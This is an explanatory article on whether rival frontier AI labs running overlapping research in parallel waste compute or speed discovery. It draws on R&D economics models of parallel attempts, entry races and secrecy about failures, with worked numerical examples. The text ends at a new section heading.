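# Rival AI Labs Working in Parallel: Wasted Resources or Faster Discovery

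## What frontier labs do in parallel and what counts as duplication

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the best existing capability. Several of them pursue overlapping ideas at the same time, on separate stocks of chips, and keep most of their methods secret, so each company probably pays for some work that a rival has already done. How much of that work is wasted and how much speeds discovery matters to anyone who forecasts AI progress from the amount of computing the industry buys, because adding up every lab's computing assumes that the labs are not repeating one another's work. The facts about duplication do not settle whether faster progress would be good.

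### The rivals in December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic lead Google by a margin that depends on the test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that their newest public models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, top an index of many benchmarks compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested the models on 206 hard tasks from fields such as chip design and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3%, Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, and Google's best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9%. The gap was smaller on Epoch's index in October, when Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied Claude Fable 5.1, just below the joint leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

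Labs that publish their models' weights are close behind. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and publishing them lets anyone download and run it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on December 3 the best of these models, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a level Anthropic had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo lagged by 177 days. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, adds Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta to the field, Kan and colleagues add Alibaba, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) adds Nvidia and SpaceXAI.

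The labs' products are very similar. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that in October the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon the same score, 53. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55. The three companies with tied models had spent heavily to reach about the same level of performance, but the scores don't show whether they used the same methods.

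### How a lab makes a model

Work on a new model starts with ideas for changing the network's design, the training data or the training procedure. Researchers first try an idea on a small model, where a test takes less computing power, and then try the promising ones on larger models. Many fail on the way, so a lab can't decide what to build from small experiments alone. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on how often an innovation that looks good at small scale disappoints at large scale. A lab can also reject an idea that would work on a larger model. Training a model to reason before it answers would plausibly have been a waste on a model as small as GPT-2, but it became very important later.

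Once the lab has settled on a recipe, it starts the final training run for the model it means to release. The run begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large body of data. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes this as training a compressor. Researchers track the prediction error, called the loss, and can use it to forecast how strong the model will be when pretraining ends. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Progress can come from either stage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's published losses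 as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which would mean that nearly all of the improvement came after pretraining. Two labs with near-identical pretraining could therefore be doing quite different research.

The standard measure of all this work is compute, the amount of calculation done or available, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP each to train, and many took far less, according to a statement by the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish that 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). For a sense of scale, take the chip speed and prices that Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume in their cost estimates.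 One Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and training might get a quarter of that out of it. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would then occupy some 50,000 such chips for three months, at a rental cost of roughly $170 million to $340 million. (Stocks of mixed chips are usually given in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one H100.)

Labs release a model last, if at all, so the public models are only part of what they are training in parallel. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and OpenAI's include one from November, as 机器之心 reported.

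### Research compute and effective compute

Research compute is the compute a lab uses to develop models rather than serve them to users. It covers experiments, synthetic data (training material that models write), unreleased models and final training runs. Exploration compute is all of this except the final runs. Denain and Wu examined three companies, and all three spent most of their research compute money on exploration. Labs use exploration to look for algorithmic progress, which means better methods and data that reach the same capability with less training compute.

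In most large networks, each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers read. Moonshot developed an alternative, Attention Residuals, that lets a layer choose among the outputs of earlier layers. A model using the version that Moonshot later built into Kimi K3 matched the standard design with 20 percent less training compute, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

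Now suppose a lab has 10 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of research compute for the year. It puts 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> into exploration, finds one technique of that quality, and uses the remaining 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for its final run. Needing 20 percent less compute is the same as getting 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as much out of each operation, so

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain = 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> × 1.25 = 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

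The model is as good as one that would have needed 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP under the old methods. Gains from unrelated techniques multiply, so a second technique with the same 25% gain would raise that figure to 6.25 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and about ten such techniques in a year would make training ten times as efficient. Epoch AI's best guess at the actual pace is also tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

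The arithmetic oversimplifies by applying the same gain to small and large runs. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat an older kind of network by a factor of 6.3 at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and by 26 at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. A few ideas like this, which help more as runs grow, may account for much of the measured progress, and better data may account for much of the rest. Either would change what duplication costs. If those few ideas matter most, large-scale testing is the expensive work for labs to repeat. If data matters most, the expensive work is collecting and cleaning it, which a rival cannot copy from a published paper.

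### Why a second discovery adds little

Economists call ideas non-rival because many labs can use the same idea at once, whereas a chip can't run two labs' experiments at the same moment. Moonshot published its experiments with Attention Residuals, so any lab can use the technique in its next run without taking it away from Moonshot. A spillover is a gain that one lab receives from another's research without paying for it. Spillovers come from publications, rumours, or simply knowing that something is possible. They also come without anyone having to explain the method, through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

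Suppose two labs each have a final run of 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If both discover the same technique, which multiplies effective compute by 1.25, each ends up with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the same as if one had discovered it and told the other. If they discover different techniques of that size and both become known, each ends up with 6.25 × 10<sup>25</sup>. But if they keep those techniques secret, each has only 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and while the secrets hold, the best model is no better than if the labs had done identical research. Different discoveries improve the best model only to the extent that they spread between labs, so overlap and leakage have to be studied together.

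### Four things that go by the name of duplication

Duplication is work that repeats what another lab has done or is doing, whether or not the repetition is useful. Redundancy is the part of duplication that adds nothing to the frontier. People who complain about duplication tend to group together at least four activities, some much more redundant than others.

The most visible duplication is that every lab does its own final training run. When two runs follow much the same recipe, the later one mainly gives its owner a product to sell and does little to advance the frontier. But a final run is also among the largest tests a lab makes of its ideas. Ideas often work differently at larger scale, so two full-size runs on different recipes can reveal things that no number of small experiments would.

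Labs also run the same experiments, usually without knowing it. Failed experiments are the worst case, because a lab has little reason to publish that an idea failed at large scale, and its rivals may then spend the same money to find out. Some of this repetition is useful, since an idea that fails with one lab's data and network may work with another's. Most of the repetition probably isn't useful, and outsiders can hardly observe it.

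Another case is independent discovery, where two labs separately find the same working technique. Both attempts may have been sensible even if the second success looks redundant in hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand which lab would succeed, or whether either would. If the first lab kept the technique secret, the second discovery also means more people know it, which makes it more likely to spread.

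Finally, labs repeat known results in order to check them or build on them. This is the cheapest kind of duplication and often the most useful. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor that learns what works can skip much of the exploration and spend a fraction of the original cost. A lab that wants Attention Residuals in its own model still has to test them there, and may find that the 20 percent saving is smaller or larger. A lab that is catching up can also contribute new techniques. In *Kimi K3*, the newsletter Interconnects described that model as the work of a lab scaling up known areas, but the model contains a technique that Moonshot developed itself.

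### Cost, speed and profit

Arguments about waste often stall because the two sides measure different things. One measure is how much the whole industry spends per discovery, another is how soon the best available model improves, and a third is the individual lab's profit.

Suppose one lab, spending a year's budget on a research problem, has a 30% chance of solving it. A second lab with the same budget and an independent 30% chance raises the odds that at least one of them solves it within the year to 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). Spending doubles but the chance of success does not, so the expected cost per solution rises about 18%, from 3.3 budgets to 3.9. The second lab is therefore wasteful when judged by cost per solution but a large help when judged by speed, since it makes a solution that year 70% more likely. If both labs had tried exactly the same approach, so that they succeeded or failed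 together, the cost per solution would have doubled and no solution would have come sooner.

A lab that spends a year matching a rival's model may earn its money back from customers without advancing the frontier at all. So an executive who says that a lab's research pays for itself and an economist who says that the industry pays too much per discovery may both be right. Openness tends to help the field but put the lab at some disadvantage. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures would show competitors where the company stands, and called this a real consideration against it. In July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, Axios observed that their valuations depended on frontier AI remaining scarce.

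### Three positions and where they part

Three broad positions are open to someone trying to judge the industry's parallel effort:

1. Parallel effort speeds discovery, because the labs try different things, learn from one another and spend more than they would without rivals.
2. Parallel effort wastes resources, because secretive labs with similar ideas pay repeatedly for the same results, and the same compute would achieve more if they coordinated.
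3. Frontier progress depends mainly on the leading lab's own compute, so what the other labs spend makes little difference to the best model, whether or not it is redundant.

People who see the labs' parallel work as wasteful and people who think it speeds discovery disagree about how much the labs' research overlaps, how fast results pass from one lab to another, how soon other labs can match a breakthrough, whether rivalry raises the total that companies invest, and whether one pooled project with the same compute would move faster. Much of the disagreement is about the value of one number, the parallel-research exponent λ. If E is the amount of research running at once, the speed of progress is proportional to E<sup>λ</sup>. Doubling the effort doubles the speed if λ = 1, multiplies it by about 1.4 if λ = 0.5, and doesn't change it if λ = 0.

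If parallel effort speeds discovery, the best available model should improve noticeably faster when a new company enters with as much compute as the current leader. The other two positions both predict a small effect, one because the newcomer would mostly repeat existing work, and the other because its findings would matter little next to what the leader can do with its own chips. Those two positions make different predictions about what would happen if all the labs kept their chips and shared every result. Progress should speed up sharply if repetition is slowing it, and barely change if the limit is the scale at which the leading lab can test and train.

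## The case that parallel effort speeds discovery

The economic argument for letting several teams work on the same problem at once comes from weapons research. In the 1950s the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute, studied how the US Air Force developed aircraft and missiles. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) concluded that the Air Force should often start several competing designs, test them early and drop the weaker ones as evidence came in. He thought this strategy made most sense when the technical advance was large, the best design was uncertain, and a prototype cost little compared with the whole system.

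### Nelson's fighter aircraft

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) sets out a worked example from Nelson's 1961 journal article. The Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and fly. The tests have a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, and a 60% chance of revealing a poor one, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes only one aircraft and picks a good design if it has one.

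| Prototypes | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost plus $1 million per month ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

A second prototype costs another $10 million, but it raises the chance of having a good design from 40% to 64% (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). A good design saves $50 million, so the extra 24 percentage points are worth $12 million. Two prototypes are therefore cheaper and faster than one. A third costs more than it saves in development, but it pays for itself if each month saved is worth $1 million to the Air Force. Nelson wrote that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts."

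Scherer added the last row of the table, which shows a plan Nelson had not considered. Under this plan, a developer builds one prototype and starts another only if the first turns out badly. It is the cheapest plan but also the slowest, so parallel work usually means paying more to finish sooner. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much delay costs. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building prototypes one after another does worse than building two, three or four at once.

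This argument assumes that inexpensive early tests reveal a lot. Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, checked that assumption against about fifty RAND case studies, most of them military. A jet engine could run into serious trouble even after its developer had spent $150 million, but a preliminary model costing $5 million to $15 million gave much better predictions than a design study. In seven of eight missile programmes, estimates of the completion date improved fairly steadily as work went on. Klein also found that almost all the outstanding programmes had tested rudimentary hardware early and pursued several approaches to the hard problems. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the cases were not a random sample, and good managers may both test early and succeed for other reasons.

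Frontier labs easily meet Nelson's conditions about large advances and uncertainty, but it's less clear that their early trials are cheap. One small-model experiment costs very little compared with a final training run, but exploration as a whole takes most of the research compute budget, and small tests often give misleading results. When only a nearly full-sized run can show which version works best, trying five versions costs nearly five times as much as trying one, so Nelson's argument supports trying fewer.

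### How many attempts are worth paying for

The earlier example of two labs, each with an independent 30% chance of solving a problem, extends to any number of labs. If n labs each make one independent attempt with the same chance p of success, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

If five labs each have an independent 30% chance of success, all five fail with probability 0.7<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.17, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 83%.

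An additional attempt makes a difference only if all the others fail, so the nth attempt raises the chance of success by p(1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup>. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, derived the rule that attempts should be added as long as that increase, multiplied by the value of a success, exceeds the cost of one attempt. The next table applies the rule to a success worth ten times the cost of an attempt. Its last two columns are in units of that cost.

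| Attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds | Value added by the last attempt | Total value minus total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 51.0% | 2.10 | 3.10 |
| 3 | 65.7% | 1.47 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 76.0% | 1.03 | 3.60 |
| 5 | 83.2% | 0.72 | 3.32 |

Four attempts is the best number, because the fourth is just worth its cost and the fifth is not. But getting the number slightly wrong does little harm. With five labs on this problem, the industry loses about 0.28 times the cost of one attempt, compared with 1.6 times that cost if only one lab tries.

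The best number of attempts depends heavily on the size of the prize. If a success is worth the cost of a hundred attempts rather than ten, the best number rises to ten. If each attempt has only a 5% chance of success, the larger prize justifies 32 attempts, while the smaller one doesn't justify any. The best number also depends on whose gains one counts. Scherer notes that an innovator commonly captures only part of the benefit, so society gains from more attempts than private companies would find profitable. If a success is worth ten attempts to the lab that achieves it and fifty to society as a whole, the best number for society is eight. Tandon's *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* argues that competition for a single prize can push the number of entrants past even that level.

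It can also be more profitable to hold some attempts back until earlier ones have failed. Scherer considered a case where each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success pays $25,000 a year until year 25. If all the trials run in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66% chance of success. If a second round runs only when the first fails, it is worth planning for up to 174 trials. This raises the chance of success to 83% and the expected length of the research from 1 year to 1.42. Two rounds are substantially more profitable than one, but third and fourth rounds add little. The second round helps because it can be cancelled if the first succeeds. A single research manager can do that easily, but a company whose rival has secretly solved a problem will keep paying to solve it.

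Inventions differ enormously in value. Scherer reports studies in which the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48% and 93% of all the profits. Scherer also modelled the search for innovations as throwing darts at a board with 100 hidden payoffs, most of them small and a few very large. At $6,000 a throw, a player who could see the payoffs and aim perfectly would throw about 22 darts. Players throwing at random did best on average with 50, although the results varied a lot. When they threw 100, about 36 landed on a payoff that an earlier dart had already hit. Such duplication is normal when players don't know where the large payoffs are.

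### How much sooner the first success comes

Forecasters care about when a discovery arrives as well as whether it does. Suppose each lab has the same small chance h of solving a problem in any given month, and that this chance stays constant. With n labs working independently, the chance that someone solves it in a given month is about n × h, so the expected wait for the first success is

1 ÷ (n × h) months.

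If one lab would need 60 months on average, two would need 30 and five would need 12. Each new lab saves less time than the one before, and a sixth would shorten the wait only from 12 months to 10. The total effort stays the same, provided that all the labs stop when the first succeeds. One lab working for 60 months and five labs working for 12 both use 60 lab-months. The parallel-research exponent λ therefore equals 1 in this model.

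A constant monthly chance of success implies that a lab that has worked on a problem for four years is no closer to solving it than a lab that started yesterday. That may be roughly right for a search among many possible tricks, but it's wrong for work that has to go through stages, such as building a large dataset or scaling a method up through a series of models. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of improving a robot factory. Engineers have to identify a change, make it and test it, probably several times over, and extra staff can't remove the time these steps take. Suppose every lab needs six months of preparation before it has any chance of success. One lab then takes 66 months on average and five take 18, so five labs are 3.7 times as fast, not five times, and no number of labs could get the wait below six months.

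### What several organisations add

One company could run five attempts, and governments have done so. According to Scherer, the United States initially backed five ways of making material for an atomic bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four into production. The ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the centrifuge was among the favourites, but it proved intractable, and officials cancelled its production plant eleven months later. If they had backed only their two favourites in 1941, one of the two would have failed. This example supports running parallel attempts, but it doesn't show that different organisations have to run them.

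The argument for separate organisations is that people with the same boss tend to try similar things. Scherer thought that when one organisation runs several approaches at once, the approaches tend to stay close to the ideas its professional leaders favour. He cited the Air Force's early emphasis on heat sinks to protect missile warheads re-entering the atmosphere. If the leaders exclude an unconventional approach that would have worked, the chance of success falls, however many teams are at work.

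A well-known case in AI is the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017. Google co-founder Sergey Brin discussed what happened next in a December 2025 Stanford talk, *Google Origins and AI Futures*. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* quotes him as saying that Google "messed up" by not taking the work seriously enough, not investing enough in scaling up compute, and being too scared to release chatbots because they "say dumb things." OpenAI went ahead. If Google had been the only company able to train large models, its caution would presumably have delayed the whole field. A second company with access to the same paper and a different view of the risks was enough to prevent that. One case can't show how often this happens, and it can't reveal mistakes that every lab is making at once.

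Good management can get some of the same variety within one company. Nelson's *The Link Between Science and Invention* (1962) traces the invention of the transistor at Bell Telephone Laboratories, where researchers went through three amplifier designs. The first didn't work as they had hoped. The second came unexpectedly from experiments meant to explain that failure, and the most successful design became clear only near the end. Nelson concluded that the scientists doing the work knew things about its promise that a research director couldn't, and that Bell Labs was right to let them choose their own projects. This is a case against central planning of research, but Bell Labs was a single organisation. Its example suggests that discovery depends on how many people can back an idea without someone else's permission. Adding companies is one way to raise that number, and perhaps the most reliable,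 since no executive can shut down a rival's project.

*The Cutting Edge* (Lorell and Levaux, 1998), a RAND history of American fighter aircraft since the Second World War, covers the industry Nelson first studied. It starts from RAND research indicating that intense competition among three or more companies promotes innovation. Part of that effect could come from competitive pressure on budgets and effort rather than from a wider range of designs.

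People who oppose merging AI projects sometimes point to nuclear fusion. They say that many small groups were trying different reactors in the 1960s and learning quickly. Then supporters of one design, the doughnut-shaped tokamak, persuaded governments to spend the money on a few very large machines. Most work on the alternatives stopped, and progress became very slow. They argue that a much better design may have existed, but nobody had the funds to find it.

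The history behind this analogy is not settled, and there is a competing explanation for fusion's slow decades. In *Racing Towards Fusion and AI* (2025), Heninger, who worked in fusion before turning to AI policy, credits the recent growth in fusion companies largely to a new material. In 2018 researchers at MIT developed a superconducting tape that allows magnetic fields twice as strong as those planned for ITER, the large international fusion experiment. With stronger fields, a reactor can be one-eighth the size, which brought the cost within reach of private investors. Many of the new companies use designs that physicists have studied for decades. If Heninger is right, the lack of a good magnet may have held fusion back more than the lack of variety did. A defender of the analogy could reply that a less concentrated field would have tried better magnets sooner. Commonwealth Fusion Systems,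 the company that grew out of the MIT group, also supplies the tape to its competitors, so they don't each have to reinvent it.

A second organisation can also help by getting the same result as the first. Suppose that one in ten of the ideas labs test would improve a large model, and that a small-scale test comes out positive for 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones. After one positive test, the chance that the idea is good is only 31%. If a second lab tests it independently and also gets a positive result, the chance rises to 64%, and a third lab's positive result raises it to 88%. A lab that repeats its own test learns less, because a flaw in its data or code can produce the same false result twice. The first lab can benefit without seeing its rival's notes, because a competitor's release of a model that uses a technique is evidence that the technique survived testing at scale.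 Other labs get no such evidence from experiments that a lab keeps entirely secret.

### Attempts that differ and successes that spread

The calculation that gave five labs an 83% chance of success assumed that their attempts were independent. If there is instead a 50% chance that all five have in effect chosen the same approach, and so succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 83%, or about 57%. Just 2.3 independent labs would have the same chance, so more than half of the five labs' effort adds nothing to the chance of success.

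Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, point out that many scientific problems, and many ways to attack them, are publicly known, so separate teams can easily settle on the same approach. The number of labs or experiments therefore doesn't show how many approaches are being tried. Letina (2016), in *The road not taken*, distinguishes the variety of an industry's research, meaning the share of possible projects that at least one company tries, from the number of companies working on each project. A new entrant helps discovery mainly by adding variety, and knowing whether frontier labs differ enough to do this requires comparing their actual research.

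Secrecy limits the gain even when the attempts are independent, because each lab still has only a 30% chance of having the solution unless it learns of another lab's success. The loss grows when discoveries build on one another. Suppose progress takes ten successive discoveries, and a lab working alone has a constant monthly chance of making each one and needs a year on average. One lab then takes ten years on average. Five labs that share every discovery immediately average 2.4 months per step and finish in two years. If they share nothing, each must make all ten discoveries itself, and the fastest takes about 6.6 years on average, because good and bad luck tend to even out over ten steps. Five labs are then only 1.5 times as fast as one, and λ is about 0.25 instead of 1.

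Real labs fall somewhere between these extremes, depending on how long their discoveries stay secret. In this example, if a discovery leaks within a few weeks, the labs keep most of the fivefold gain. If it stays secret for a year, an average rival has time to make the same discovery itself.

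## The case that parallel effort wastes resources

In the earlier example, where each attempt has a 30% chance of success and a success is worth ten times the cost of an attempt, four labs is the best number, but nothing stops more from entering. A company enters if it expects to profit, and its expected earnings include the chance of taking a prize that a rival would otherwise have won. Entry can therefore be profitable even when it hardly changes the odds that anyone succeeds.

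### Nine entrants where four would be best

Suppose n companies try, and if several succeed, chance decides which of them gets the whole prize. Each company is equally likely to be the winner, so in units of the cost of one attempt each expects to earn

(1 − 0.7<sup>n</sup>) × 10 ÷ n.

New companies keep entering as long as this is at least 1.

| Companies | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected earnings of each | Value added by the last one | Total value minus total cost |
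|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76.0% | 1.90 | 1.03 | 3.60 |
| 6 | 88.2% | 1.47 | 0.50 | 2.82 |
| 8 | 94.2% | 1.18 | 0.25 | 1.42 |
| 9 | 96.0% | 1.07 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 97.2% | 0.97 | 0.12 | −0.28 |

Nine companies enter. The ninth expects to earn 1.07, but it adds only 0.17 to the total, and the other 0.9 or so comes from its rivals' expected winnings. Together, the last five companies spend 5 and add 2, which wipes out about five-sixths of the net gain that four companies would have produced.

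Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, analysed a race of this kind that unfolds over time. Each company pays up front for a constant chance of finishing each month, and the first to finish takes everything. Loury found that, for any given number of companies, each spends more than would be best for the group because it ignores the damage to its rivals' prospects. Too many companies also enter. If very small research programmes are inefficient, companies keep entering until no profit is left, and each ends up with a programme smaller than its most productive size.

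Suppose again that a problem takes one lab 60 months on average. Adding a sixth lab shortens the expected wait from 12 months to 10. If the prize is $60 million and the interest rate is 10% a year, getting it two months sooner is worth about $0.8 million. But the sixth lab's one-in-six chance of taking the whole prize is worth about $9.2 million to it, so it would be willing to pay eleven times what its contribution is worth. This kind of waste raises the cost of a discovery but doesn't delay it. In Loury's model, each company spends less as more of them join, yet the first success is always expected sooner.

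Nine entrants may be close to the best number for society. If a success is worth fifty times the cost of an attempt to society, rather than ten, the best number is eight, as the earlier calculation showed. Tandon's point that competition for a single prize can push entry past the socially best number still holds, but the ninth attempt reduces society's net gain, which is about 39 times the cost of an attempt, by only 0.14 times that cost. So the complaint about too many entrants is strongest when the winner captures most of the benefit, and weak when most of it goes to customers and other researchers.

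Parallel effort can be wasteful even without a single prize, so the common reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all earn revenue from models of similar quality is not enough to refute the argument. If all the companies that succeed split the ten equally, each expects to earn exactly what it did before, and nine still enter. The amount of waste depends on whether a second success creates new value or mainly takes customers from the first.

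How hard the successful companies compete also matters. In *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) assumed that companies with the same innovation cut prices until none of them profits from it. A project then pays only if every rival's project fails, which is also the only case in which society needed it. The nth attempt in the example therefore earns 10 × 0.3 × 0.7<sup>n−1</sup>, so companies stop at four. They also let each company run several projects, and found that the total doesn't depend on the number of companies, so one company would run all four projects and two companies would run two each. Sah and Stiglitz concluded that the market does too little research, because customers usually gain more from an innovation than its owner earns.

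Frontier labs probably fall between these cases. Customers can switch between similar models, which pushes prices down, but a lab that matches its rivals can still make money. On a problem like the one in the example, labs would then make more than four attempts but fewer than nine. The assumption that companies enter until profits disappear is also doubtful for AI, because few companies can raise the money for a frontier lab.

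In *Competition and Sequential Research and Development*, Balmaceda (2025) models a market without a single prize, where one company's innovation doesn't wipe out the value of another's, as with rival antidepressants or computer processors. Each company pays to learn gradually whether its idea is good, then adopts or drops it. In the model, fiercer competition generally makes companies spend longer on research, but it can raise or lower the chance that they adopt the idea, depending on how it changes the extra profit from adopting. More research therefore doesn't reliably produce more innovation, even in a market with room for several winners.

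### Failures that nobody reports

In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone interested to work on an unsolved problem publicly on his blog. Twenty-seven people posted about 800 mathematical comments, many of them containing mistakes, and solved a more general version of the problem in 37 days. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, attribute the speed to participants not having to repeat each other's failed ideas. They contrast the project with Andrew Wiles's work on Fermat's Last Theorem, which he pursued in secret for eight years, publishing an old paper every six months so that colleagues wouldn't guess what he was working on.

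Akcigit and Liu built a model with two companies and two lines of research to show why competitors keep failures to themselves. The risky line leads either to a large prize or to a dead end, and nobody knows which until one of the companies gets a result. The safe line is certain to lead to a smaller prize. On both lines, the first company to succeed takes the whole prize, and the stronger company gets results faster. Each company can see the other's successes, but not its failures or which line it is working on. A company that leaves a line can't go back to it.

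Both companies start on the risky line because its expected prize is larger. If one reaches a dead end and announces it, its rival will move to the safe line at once, and the two will race for the smaller prize. If it says nothing, it can work on the safe line alone while its rival continues towards the dead end. The company therefore does better by staying silent, however small the safe prize is. The rival keeps spending until it reaches the dead end too or finds out about it another way. For example, if the first company wins the safe prize early in the race, the rival can infer that the company reached a dead end on the risky line.

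Secrecy also makes companies give up on good ideas. A company that has heard nothing from its rival has to guess why. The rival may still be working, or it may have found a dead end and quietly left, and the longer the silence lasts, the likelier the second explanation becomes. Let g be the initial chance that the risky line is good, and let a be the rival's monthly rate of getting results. After t months without news, a company that has found nothing itself should put the chance at

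g ÷ (1 + (1 − g) × a × t).

Akcigit and Liu illustrated this with figures based on pharmaceutical industry reports. The risky line has a 17% chance of being good, in which case it is worth $1.4 billion, while the safe line is worth $87 million. The stronger company gets results at a rate of 6.5% a month and the weaker one at 2.6%. After 36 months with no news, the weaker company's estimate of the chance that the risky line is good has fallen from 17% to about 6%. The expected prize on that line is now about $80 million, so the company moves to the safe line, even if its rival is still working on the risky one and has found nothing wrong. If the two companies shared their information, neither would leave the risky line before one of them had a result.

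The next table compares what happens when the companies hide their failures with what happens when they share them.

| | Failures secret | Failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| Company-years of risky research per successful drug | 14.9 | 11.0 |
| Research cost per successful risky drug | $499 million | $382 million |
| Average time on the risky line, weaker company | 16.1 months | 10.9 months |
| Average time on the risky line, stronger company | 13.8 months | 10.9 months |

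Secrecy raises the cost of a successful risky drug by about 31%. Almost all of the lost profit comes from companies repeating each other's dead ends rather than switching away from the risky project too early. But Akcigit and Liu estimate that early switching delays the risky discovery by almost four years, which would matter a great deal to patients. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of the drug industry. The loss could be larger with more companies, since each one might pay to explore the same dead end.

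Several of the model's assumptions fit AI labs well. A lab can hide a failed experiment more easily than a drug company can hide a failed clinical trial, and it always has other projects that could use its chips. It also gains when a rival spends months on a method that doesn't work, even if the two aren't competing for the same prize.

Other assumptions fit AI labs less well. In the model, a dead end for one company is a dead end for both, but a training method that fails at one lab may work at another. The model also assumes that every success is public. Labs often hide theirs, so a rival's silence is less discouraging than the model implies. Still, if three competitors release models without a certain technique, a fourth might assume that they had tried it and failed, when none of them had tested it at scale.

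### Paying for dead ends

A company could in principle sell information about its failures, but a buyer who inspects the information before paying no longer needs to buy it. Akcigit and Liu therefore propose a mediator. Both companies deposit money in advance. The first to prove that it has reached a dead end receives a payment from the other's deposit, and both then move to the safe line of research.

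The payments have to meet three conditions. A company must gain more by reporting a dead end at once than by keeping the safe line to itself for a while. It must not want to leave the scheme after finding a dead end. Before either company has found anything, each must expect to do at least as well inside the scheme as outside it.

The necessary payments are small. If the safe prize is worth $10 million more than the cost of winning it, the weaker company needs $4.7 million for a report and the stronger one needs $1.8 million. The weaker company needs more because its report brings a stronger competitor onto the safe line. The scheme recovers about $22 million.

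Akcigit and Liu don't claim that the scheme is practical, and it would be particularly hard to run for AI. It works only if companies can prove their failures. Other researchers can confirm a useful technique by training a model with it, but a failed run might come from a bug, poor data or the wrong settings. A lab could also report a false dead end to steer its rivals away from a promising idea. The scheme also covers one known research line with one possible failure, while a lab abandons many small ideas, most of which aren't worth a contract.

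Making failures visible wouldn't remove all the waste. Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, studied two companies that can see each other's research and choose between an established method and a new one that may not work. The first to succeed gets the larger share of the reward, and the other gets the rest. If the companies are equally good with the new method, or if the reward is split equally, their choices maximise their joint profit. Otherwise, the weaker company spends longer on the new method than would maximise joint profit.

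When the winner's share is large enough, the weaker company continues with the new method even after the established one has become its better chance of a breakthrough. Its failures make the new method look worse, so its stronger rival gives up on it sooner. This makes discovery slower and more expensive. A cartel, in which the two companies act as one, also delays discovery because the weaker company drops the new method too soon. Das and Klein found that the breakthrough comes soonest when the winner gets a premium, but not everything.

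They interpret the premium as patent protection. Patents matter little between frontier labs, but being first can still bring customers, investment and recruits. Since other labs also earn revenue, the premium is probably moderate. A moderate premium makes the most harmful version of this behaviour less likely, but some excess duplication would remain because labs differ in ability.

### Crowding on the same projects

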